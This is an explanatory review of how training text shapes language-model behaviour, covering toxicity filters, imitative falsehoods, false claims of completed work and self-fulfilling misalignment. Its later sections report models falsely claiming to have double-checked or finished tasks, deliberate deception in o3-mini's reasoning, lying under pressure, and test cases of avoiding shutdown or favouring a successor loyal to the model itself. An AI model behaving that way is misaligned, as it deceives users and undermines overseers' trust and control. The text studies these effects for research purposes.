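The harm filters often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check, the program used on the Pile, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Quality filters left in most of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the flagged ones, and the Reddit-based one removed 45% of all sentences but 31% of the flagged ones. Harmful sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after either quality filter was applied.

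### Filtering for quality and for toxicity

In 2023 experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing low-quality text and removing toxic text had opposite effects. The team filtered C4 with a quality classifier and a toxicity classifier, each at several levels of strictness. They then tested how often each trained model wrote toxic text and how well it recognised toxic text by others.

| Text removed before training | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text | Answering questions |
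|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | more | better | better |
| Most toxic | less | worse | worse |

Removing the lowest-quality 9% of documents raised the average score on question-answering tests by 2.5%. Removing the most toxic 14% lowered it by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Having less text may explain some of that loss, but the quality filter improved scores even when it removed more than half of the documents. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on a corpus with the *least* toxic documents removed.

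Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts suggest one reason why quality filtering increased toxic output. If a quality filter removes toxic sentences less often than other sentences, toxic sentences make up a larger share of the training text. Books, for example, score highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality text also made the models more toxic.

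The experiments used only one model per corpus, so some small differences may be due to chance. Google's Perspective API both selected the toxic documents and scored the models' output. A model trained without text that Perspective rates as toxic will tend to get low toxicity scores, even if it still writes insults that Perspective misses.

### Why a model needs examples of toxic text

To predict the next word of an abusive post, a model must learn which words insult whom and how people hint at a slur without writing it. A model trained on few such posts has little need to learn this. Longpre and colleagues gave every model extra training on labelled examples before testing how well it recognised abuse, but this did not fully make up for what the models trained on filtered text had missed.

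Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose an explanation based on how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal values. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

entanglement = the largest |cosine(i, j)| over all other concepts j

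A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, while a value near 1 means it shares a direction with something else, so the model easily confuses the two. In a tiny model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, the rarest patterns were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them made them less so.

They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 text plus increasing proportions of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the proportion rose from 0 to 25%. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal values also became more accurate, by about one percentage point on average.

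The 4chan posts made the base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of responses to prompts from the test set ToxiGen. Steering means shifting the model's internal values away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
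| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Weak steering barely affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced toxicity to 2.6 in the model trained with 4chan posts, but harmed its predictions more than the clean model's. Steering became less effective once 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

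Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter out toxic text, which goes too far. Their experiment is newer than the one by Longpre and colleagues, but its models had fewer parameters and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current chatbots train on. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the models with 4chan posts also trained on more text overall. 4chan, a forum full of abuse, is also very different from the mixture of pornography, health advice and song lyrics that C4's blocklist removed.

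### Filtering by how a text describes people

A more selective filter would keep a page about Arab people but remove a slur against them. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM for this purpose. It searches text for 97 keywords that can refer to groups of people, in ten categories including race, religion and disability. A small language model then checks whether each keyword refers to a person, as in "Asian visitor" but not "Asian cuisine". A second model labels the sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group.

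They used these labels to find words that are unusually common near a group, a, in sentences with a particular attitude, r. The score for a word w is

score = min( p(w|a) / average p(w|a), p(r|w,a) / average p(r|w,a) )

The first average is over all groups in the category. The second is over the three attitudes, so it is always 1/3. Suppose "terrorist" appears in 2% of sentences about Arab people and in 0.4% of sentences about the average group, and that 60% of the sentences about Arab people that contain the word are negative. The two ratios are 5 and 1.8, and the score is the smaller one, 1.8. A word therefore scores high only if it is both typical of the group and linked to the attitude. Without the second ratio, the top words for "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian".

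Udagawa and colleagues applied the system to sentences from more than 3 million Common Crawl documents and then deleted negative sentences until such sentences made up at most 1% of those about each group. The probability of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its earlier value, and the probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19%. Positive associations such as "generosity" stayed the same or rose slightly.

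Udagawa and colleagues did not train any models, so their results provide little evidence about bias in models. Deleting sentences labelled negative is almost certain to make negative words rarer in the remaining text. The method also removes true statements. One example they give of a sentence to delete is a report that three white men attacked someone while making racist comments. A corpus without such reports would contain fewer slurs against the attackers' group, but also less evidence that racist attacks happen.

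### Benefits and costs

Researchers disagree about filters that judge content, though few object to removing menus and duplicates. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. Luccioni and Viviano, whose work Longpre and colleagues discuss, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl and called for stronger filtering. Both positions fit the evidence, because a word list can remove a page about marriage law and still miss an insult that uses only ordinary words.

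The case for quality filters is fairly strong, since they improved models' performance on most of the skills that Longpre and colleagues tested. Stricter filtering can also reduce some stereotypes, as the strictest educational filter seemed to do in the comparison of 25 corpora. But "quality" partly means resemblance to Wikipedia or to pages that Reddit users link to, so a developer who wants a model to understand home inspectors or quilters needs to add their text back.

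Removing toxic text is harder to justify for a chatbot. Removal makes a base model less toxic, but post-training can also do that, and a model that can't recognise abuse is less useful for moderating it. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers' interest had shifted from filtering harmful text to post-training, and that most recent reports did not describe their filters in enough detail to reproduce them.

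The harm to particular groups is plausible but poorly measured. Dodge and colleagues predict that models will work badly on text by and about minorities if developers filter it out, but they didn't train models to test this. Longpre and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, made models worse at handling language from under-represented communities. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of that language for training without consent could threaten people's privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without imitating it.

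Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tested this method for comparison. They began each training document with a sentence stating whether the text was toxic, then prompted the finished model with the label for harmless text. Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts it fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

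## Common misconceptions and insincere set phrases

Quality filters don't check whether a page is true, so a filtered corpus still contains plenty of superstition, folk medicine and legal myth. A model that learns to predict this text will sometimes repeat it. It will also repeat phrases such as "I double-checked the figures", which may be false coming from a model even if they were true of the person who wrote them. The model makes these errors because the false statement is a likely continuation of the text, whereas it gets a birthday wrong because its training text hardly mentions the right one and it has to guess.

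### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability in the text the model learned from. It contrasts these falsehoods with ordinary mistakes, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. A model that learned its text better would make fewer mistakes like that. But when GPT-3 wrote that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, it repeated a common misconception, and better learning could make that error more likely.

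To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They tested the questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they learned to write another 380 without testing them first.

Under the strict scoring, a statement counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so advice on staking a vampire is false even though it is accurate about vampire stories. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

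| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3, with its best prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |

More than half of GPT-3's truthful answers avoided the question. The human participant had internet access and about two minutes per question. A second person chose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the questions and disagreed with the answer key on seven, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

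### Why larger models did worse

Larger models do better on most tests, but on TruthfulQA the largest model in each family was generally the least truthful. The largest of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, for example, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

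This is what we would expect if the false answers come from the training text, because larger models predict that text more accurately. But there are at least three other explanations.

Small models gave fewer false answers partly because they said less, since larger models gave more informative answers as well as more false ones. But Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to true and false answers, so a model can't avoid errors by saying little. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was still 12% less truthful than the version with 125 million.

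The selection of questions may also have been unfair to the largest GPT-3 model, because questions were kept or dropped based on its mistakes. That can't explain the same trend in EleutherAI's models, which weren't used to select the questions.

Finally, odd wording may have confused the models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. For example, they might replace the mirror with a light bulb, which has no associated superstition. On these control questions, larger models did better in every model family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models scored well. Rewording the original questions while keeping their meaning made little difference to the scores. The form of the questions was therefore not the main problem.

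Lin and colleagues accept that the models could have a subtler weakness in handling meaning. Their evidence about the training text is also indirect, because they inferred from the models' answers that the text contains these false claims and did not count them.

### What later scores mean

Lin and colleagues expected that training models to be truthful would help more than making them larger, and results for newer models soon suggested they were right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that most leading models had high scores on truthfulness benchmarks by 2025. The finding that larger models are less truthful therefore applies to the base models of 2021, not current assistants.

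A high score shows that an assistant avoids well-known myths when someone asks about them plainly. The base model's associations with those myths may remain, because post-training can change the answers without removing the associations, as it seems to do with stereotypes. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Lin and colleagues warn that success on general knowledge may not carry over to specialised subjects or long conversations.

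A more basic objection, from *The MASK Benchmark*, is that many tests of truthfulness measure accuracy (whether a model has the facts right) rather than honesty (whether its statements match what it otherwise treats as true). Leading models often lied when pressured to, and larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

### Counting a myth against its correction

The obvious test of imitative falsehoods would be to count how often a corpus states and how often it corrects each misconception, then compare the ratio with models' answers. No published study seems to do this.

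A person or a model would have to label each passage, because a phrase search would also match corrections. A correction usually repeats the myth, as in "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis".

The ratio for the whole corpus could also mislead, because the answer depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles:

P(false answer) = Σ P(kind of text | prompt) · P(false answer | kind of text)

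Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 that a question about mirrors begins a page of folklore and 0.7 that it begins a science page. If folklore pages give the false answer 90% of the time and science pages give it 5% of the time, the model will give it about 31% of the time (0.27 + 0.035). If a more serious prompt lowers the probability of folklore to 0.1, the model will give the false answer 13.5% of the time, with no change to the training text.

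Lin and colleagues found that the prompt strongly affected how truthful GPT-3 was. But the share of answers that were both true and informative stayed about the same, so the better prompts mainly replaced false answers with evasive ones.

The most closely related experiments fine-tune models on algebra mistakes to simulate students. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), a model needed 2,000 correct examples to solve problems with 90% accuracy, but only 800 examples to learn some errors, such as multiplying out brackets wrongly. As it learned an error, its ability to solve problems correctly fell sharply.

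*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same loss in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that mixing in correct examples prevents it. The model still reproduced the error on the problems where it applies. A correction in the training text therefore does not necessarily cancel a misconception, since a model can learn both and produce whichever fits the context. But these models were deliberately trained on the errors, and an algebra rule is a procedure rather than a factual claim, so the results are little help in estimating how many corrections it would take to offset a myth about knuckles.

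### Untrue phrases that people accept

People who repeat a misconception believe it, but writers also use many everyday phrases that they know are untrue, and readers don't much mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites a widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker disbelieves and wants somebody else to believe. These two conditions help distinguish several kinds of false statement that look alike in text.

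| | Example | Does the writer believe it? | Does the writer want the reader to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "I double-checked the figures", from an accountant who didn't | No | Yes |
| Politeness formula | "No trouble at all", after a great deal of trouble | No | Not literally |
| Fiction | "I buried the letter in the garden", from a character in a novel | No | No |
| True of its human author | "My daughter goes to that school" | Yes | Yes |

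Some phrases don't fit neatly into one category. Someone who invents a headache to decline a dinner invitation is lying by this definition, although custom tolerates it. Someone who ticks "I have read and agree to the terms" probably hasn't read them, and the company probably knows that but still relies on the tick.

The sentence in the last row raises a question of dishonesty only when a model writes it. Whether the model is then lying depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which researchers dispute. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by defining deception by its effect, as manipulation that gives someone a false belief. They call deception strategic only when it depends on rewards or instructions, so that the system would write something true if that were better rewarded. A chatbot that mentions its daughter can mislead a reader without doing so strategically.

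### What the training text leaves out

An accountant who writes that they have checked the figures knows whether they did, but the rest of the email rarely shows it. A model trained on such emails can't learn to use the phrase only when the figures have been checked, because the text doesn't show whether they were.

Some invented numbers show the consequence. Suppose people check their work before 60% of a certain kind of email. Those who checked write "I double-checked" 90% of the time, and those who didn't write it 30% of the time. The phrase then appears in

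0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

of the emails, and it is true in 0.54/0.66 of these, or about 82%. A model that imitates the emails will also write the phrase 66% of the time. If it has no means of checking anything, the phrase is false every time.

Now suppose everybody is honest, so people who haven't checked never write the phrase. The phrase then appears in 54% of the emails and is always true. The model writes it just as often, but its claim is still false every time. In this example, removing every lie from the corpus would only reduce the share of the model's emails containing the false claim from 66% to 54%.

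The argument applies only where the preceding text gives no clue. If a log of commands and test results comes before the words "all tests pass", a model can learn to write those words only after a successful test. Claims about work recorded in the preceding text should therefore be more reliable than claims about work that would leave no trace there.

### Claims to human experience

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how much conversational text would be untrue if a machine wrote it. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and asked American crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. A machine could not truthfully say "that movie made me cry", for example. After removing careless responses, they had about four ratings per reply, from 286 people.

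| Source of the replies | Rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | almost none |
| Sympathetic listening, and appeals for a charity | about 10% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | about 14% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Small talk between crowdworkers with assigned personas | about 30% |
| The persona descriptions alone | about 50% |
| Output of the chatbot Blender | about 33% |

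Blender learned from a mixture similar to several of these sources. Its output contained about as many impossible claims as the small talk did, which is consistent with imitation. With only 100 replies per source, a figure of 20% could easily be off by 8 percentage points, so the table can't show whether Blender made such claims more often than its training text did. The crowdworkers who produced the small talk were playing characters, so some of the claims that Blender imitated were not true of the people who wrote them either.

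The ratings partly reflect people's opinions about machines. Of 215 explanations for low or middling ratings, 80 were unclear, and the most common clear reason, given 25 times, was that machines can't have feelings or preferences. A person who thinks they can would rate those replies differently. But a chatbot's claim to have a daughter is false whether or not machines can have feelings.

Gros and colleagues also tested whether stating in the prompt that the speaker is an AI assistant helps. They chose 40 opening lines that had tended to attract replies impossible for a machine. Even with this prompt, about 17% of the largest GPT-3 model's replies were impossible, give or take roughly 8 points. Models with about 1 billion parameters did no better or worse than those with 175 billion.

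The same thing happened outside the laboratory in April 2024. A parent in a private Facebook group asked whether anyone with a "2e" child, one who is both gifted and disabled, had experience of New York's programmes for gifted children. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, Meta's chatbot replied, "I have a child who is also 2e", and praised a particular school. It later apologised and wrote that it had no children.

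According to Newsday, Facebook's help page stated that the chatbot would join a group conversation if someone invited it or if a question went unanswered for an hour. The question it answered was addressed to a group of parents, and in ordinary text nearly every reply to such a question would come from a parent. In Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbots Are Intruding Into Online Communities*, the same chatbot offers a group near Boston a portable air conditioner "that I never ended up using". This is a stock phrase in second-hand adverts, where it is usually true of the seller.

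The missing-fact explanation predicts both replies, but it remains an inference. Meta doesn't release its training text, so outsiders can't trace the sentences to their source or rule out that post-training contributed.

### Claims to have done the work

Models also claim to have done things they haven't. Halstead and Westover describe this behaviour in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave it tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written and reporting the result. Models sometimes claim to have completed such tasks anyway. Halstead and Westover note that it can be hard to tell whether this is a hallucination, an attempt to please or deliberate deception when a model doesn't reason in writing. They report that o3-mini's written reasoning often reveals intentional deception in response to certain difficult requests.

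If they are right, missing facts can't fully explain the behaviour. When the reasoning states that the model hasn't carried out the algorithm, that fact is in the text directly before the answer. Halstead and Westover argue that the behaviour could follow from deliberative alignment, a post-training method in which OpenAI teaches models to reason about written safety rules. They also suggest other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

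AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reaches a more cautious conclusion from longer observation. AI Digest ran 16 models as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each and found many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which a model stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. The two accounts cover different tasks and use different standards of proof. An admission that the work is unfinished shows that the model had the information, while a stated plan to lie would also show intent. The absence of such a plan is weak evidence that the models didn't intend to deceive, because a model's written reasoning need not include everything that affects its answer.

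### Learned from people or from rewards?

Dearnaley's *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that language models learn deceit from human text. Sustaining a lie is complicated because the liar has to invent something plausible, keep it consistent and track what the other person believes. But pretraining text contains millions of examples, and a model has to learn how deceit works to predict them well.

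The second step of Dearnaley's argument concerns post-training, where rewards are occasional and imperfect, and raters may slightly prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The base model already knows how to deceive, so training that happens to reward deceit doesn't have to teach the skill from scratch. Dearnaley therefore expects a deceptive assistant to reuse what it learned from people.

Researchers could therefore look for internal activity that appears when the base model writes deceitful characters but not honest ones, then check for it in saved copies of the model throughout post-training. If the assistant is learning to be honest, this activity should become rarer, except when the user asks for a story about a liar or a discussion of lying. If it becomes more common, Dearnaley recommends abandoning the run and restarting post-training, since training against this activity might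 only teach the model to deceive in a less recognisable way.

The argument is persuasive for elaborate deception but less so for the phrase "I double-checked", which a model can learn from entirely honest text and use without a plan or any insight into the reader's mind.

The training dataset described in *The Pile* (2021) includes emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A model might learn deceptive patterns directly from these emails, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

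The suggestion is weaker than it sounds, because most of the people whose messages are in the Enron Corpus probably had no part in the wrongdoing, and those who did also sent routine emails. *Analysis of Communication Pattern with Scammers in Enron Corpus* (2015) set out to study fraudulent communication in the emails but changed its goals after finding the data unsuitable.

According to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), another study grouped the Enron emails by linguistic signs of deception but could not determine how common deception was, because nobody knows which messages were deceptive. The signs are also unreliable, since earlier research had linked deception to fewer first-person pronouns, while deceptive Enron emails seemed to contain more. We therefore have no sound estimate of how much deceit this small collection contains, and estimating it for a whole training corpus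 would be much harder.

The opposing view attributes the problem to post-training. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human raters prefer complete, polished answers and mark down those that admit ignorance. Training on these preferences teaches a model to sound sure whether or not it has grounds to be. In one example, a chatbot without a clock gives the time in Tokyo to the minute and apologises only after the user objects.

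Despite the title, DeVilling doesn't think the model lies. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. DeVilling applies the second description to a reward that measures satisfaction and ignores evidence. Accurate probabilities would not solve this, because a model could be 70% confident in each of 50 answers, get exactly 35 right, and still mislead its users by stating all 50 as plain facts. DeVilling proposes rewarding expressions of doubt when the evidence is weak.

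*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no measurements of its own, and some of its examples are weak. In one, a model invents code for a nonexistent library, but the user had called the library hypothetical. A larger problem is that GPT-3 and GPT-J stated falsehoods confidently in 2021 without any preference training, so rewards can't be the only cause.

They can be a powerful one, however. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace. Depending on the scenario, the researchers told the model that the cheapest of three products had the feature the shopper wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this out. They ran the same scenarios on Llama 3 8B before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

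| Information given to the model | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information, the share of answers that treated the feature as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the training had merely confused the model. They asked it separate multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probabilities of its answers as a measure of belief. Their Bullshit Index is

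index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this measure of belief and what the model claims to the shopper. The index is 0 if claims always follow belief. It is also 0 for a perfectly consistent liar, whose claims are always the opposite of their beliefs. It approaches 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated, which is Frankfurt's indifference to truth. After the training, the model's claims departed from its measured beliefs much more than the beliefs themselves deteriorated.

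This evidence is causal because it compares the same model before and after the training. It shows that one kind of reward can make a model confidently invent a great deal. But developers reward many things besides a shopper's immediate satisfaction, and the models in this experiment had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The measure of what a model believes is also only another answer from that model.

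The two positions can be reconciled. A model learns the phrases and the situations in which people use them during pretraining, and rewards can then make it use them far more often. How much each contributes may vary by phrase.

### How to study a single phrase

A researcher could use an open model such as Olmo 3 to measure the two contributions for "I double-checked". The numbers in this example are invented.

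The first step is to count the phrase and its variants, with and without the hyphen, separately for each stage of training, because the example conversations include real exchanges with chatbots. If an earlier model wrote the phrase in one of those exchanges, a later model would be imitating a claim that was already false. The count might be, for example, 400,000 in pretraining and 900 in the example conversations.

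Next, the researcher draws 200 uses at random from the pretraining text, and two people independently label each one. They label a use "sincere" if the surrounding text contains evidence of a check, and "insincere" if it contains evidence against one. Fiction and quotations get their own label, and so do unclear cases.

| Label | Uses |
|---|---|
| Sincere | 60 |
| Insincere | 4 |
| Fiction or quotation | 16 |
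| Impossible to tell | 120 |

Excluding fiction and quotations, anywhere from 60 to 180 of the 184 uses could be sincere (33% to 98%). A larger sample would hardly narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from missing information rather than chance. The 120 undecidable cases are still useful, because they show how often the text omits the fact that a model would need in order to use the phrase truthfully.

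The third step is to test the base model and each post-trained version on the same prompts. Half of the prompts include a record of the work that shows a check, and the other half include a complete record that shows no check.

| Model | Writes the phrase after a check | Writes the phrase without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 10% |
| After example conversations | 30% | 26% |
| After preferences and rewards | 45% | 38% |

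The right-hand column gives the rate of false claims, and the gap between the columns shows how much the phrase depends on the facts. In this example, post-training makes the phrase much more common but only slightly more truthful. Each prompt should have two matched versions, one that looks like an ordinary document for the base model and one that looks like a request for the assistant. Otherwise, part of the difference between the models could come from the prompts, as in the comparison of OLMo's stories about men and women.

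The last step is to change the training. One copy of the base model continues pretraining on ordinary text. Another trains on the same text, but with the sentences that contain the phrase replaced by others of the same total length. Each copy then goes through two separate post-training runs, one with the usual rewards and one with rewards that penalise claims the record doesn't support. The table shows how often each of the four models might falsely claim to have checked something.

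| | Usual rewards | Rewards that penalise unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38% | 6% |
| Text without the phrase | 33% | 4% |

These results would favour the polite-liar explanation, because changing the rewards has a much larger effect than changing the text. If the false claims had nearly disappeared from the bottom row instead, imitation of the phrase would be the better explanation. With 500 prompts per model, chance alone could produce a difference as small as 38% versus 33%. The researcher would also need to use several random seeds.

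Removing the phrase at this stage may also have little effect, because the base model has already been trained on it 400,000 times. Training a smaller model from scratch would be a cleaner experiment. In either case, the researcher should also count "I verified this" and "I went through it again", because a model that no longer writes one phrase can make the same false claim with another.

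## Writing about AI and the conduct of AI models

When a chatbot claims to have a daughter, it repeats what people write about themselves. People also write a great deal about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how future systems might deceive their makers. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model might therefore behave like the AIs in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when it leads the model to act against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by lying to them or resisting being switched off.

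In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if its training text includes predictions that such models will have them. Turner asked researchers to build a dataset, use it to measure existing models and, if the results supported the hypothesis, compare remedies on a small scale. Turner recommended that a company then try the remedies on a large scale.

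There are two ways writing about AI could lead a model to behave like the AIs it describes. A story in which a computer lies to its crew gives the model an example to imitate. An essay warning that AIs will lie gives no such example, so the model would have to learn the claim that AIs will lie and then act on it when a prompt identifies the model as an AI. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. For example, a model trained on news reports that a certain chatbot always answers in German might answer in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

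Some models have deceived users or avoided shutdown in tests, much as fictional computers do, but the resemblance doesn't show where the behaviour came from. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it was never trained on stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying that the idea that such stories influence models was still "pretty hypothetical".

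### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, describes the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied what the text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most documents about AI. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and randomly chosen repeats of other documents took their place.
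- The "misalignment added" model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action. These made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.
- The "alignment added" model had the same amount of synthetic text, but the AI in these documents behaves well. Often it considers the harmful action first and then rejects it.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current model's goals.

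Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and 1,503 came from a textbook. Other language models then wrote about 15 million synthetic documents, including mock research papers, news reports and film plots. Each article question had roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. The textbook questions had none, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

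The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large and extends to the textbook questions. Adding misaligned examples had a much smaller effect, which did not extend to those questions.

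A model that guesses would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could both come from models with hardly any consistent preference. The best evidence that bad examples can do harm comes from versions that received them late in training. When the team added the misaligned documents only during midtraining, the share of misaligned choices rose to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. When they added them only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic, the shares rose to 74% and 68%. Guessing can't produce scores that high. However, ordinary corpora don't devote half of their last billion tokens to AIs behaving badly.

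### What filtering showed

The filtered model is the most relevant to Turner's hypothesis because it shows the effect of text that people actually wrote. With most of that text filtered out, the share of misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions.

The blocklist removed much more than stories about evil machines, so this doesn't show that those stories were responsible. It flagged any document that contained even one term such as "large language model" or the name of an AI company, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" anywhere in the text. The documents it removed included a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript about what would happen if humans shared the planet with an equally intelligent species. Tice and colleagues chose such a broad filter to be confident that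 little writing about AI remained.

The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Every question appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50%. Choosing by position therefore moves any score towards 50%. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A figure of 60% would arise if a model chose the first option automatically a fifth of the time and otherwise ignored the order. If such a model made the misaligned choice 31% of the time when it did consider the options, its overall score would be

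0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% = 34.8%

A bias of this size could explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The rest may be a real effect of the text, but the team trained only one model per version because a full run cost about $35,000 and they could not afford to repeat each one with several random seeds.

### What survived post-training

Each version then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe except for the last stage, training with rewards. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the article questions. In the last column, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

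| Version | Base model | After post-training | With the "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misalignment added at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Alignment added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Alignment added at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Most of the benefit of the positive documents remained, but the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 6. The differences between versions also persisted when the team trained the models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code unrelated to safety.

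Strangely, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why models trained on 4chan posts became less toxic after treatment. But the model trained on the misaligned documents at the end stayed worse than the unfiltered one, so the timing must matter, and nobody has explained why.

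The post-training may also have been unusually weak for this purpose, because its safety examples mainly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Post-training with more relevant examples might remove most of the remaining differences.

The team's comparison with other models supports this. The chat version of OLMo 2 7B, which wasn't trained on the synthetic documents, made the misaligned choice 17% of the time without a special prompt and 8% with the "harmless" prompt. That is close to the 13% and 9% for the model with alignment added throughout. A model can therefore reach a low misalignment rate without the documents, though this doesn't show that they were useless, because OLMo 2 differs in many other ways.

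### The same documents in a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested a model closer to a commercial product. It was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and had been through ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative ones. A third copy skipped this step.

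All three copies then learned to reason in writing, first from examples and then from rewards for correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy with positive documents did best and the one with negative documents did worst, as expected. All three copies did much better overall than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the gaps between copies were smaller. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions.

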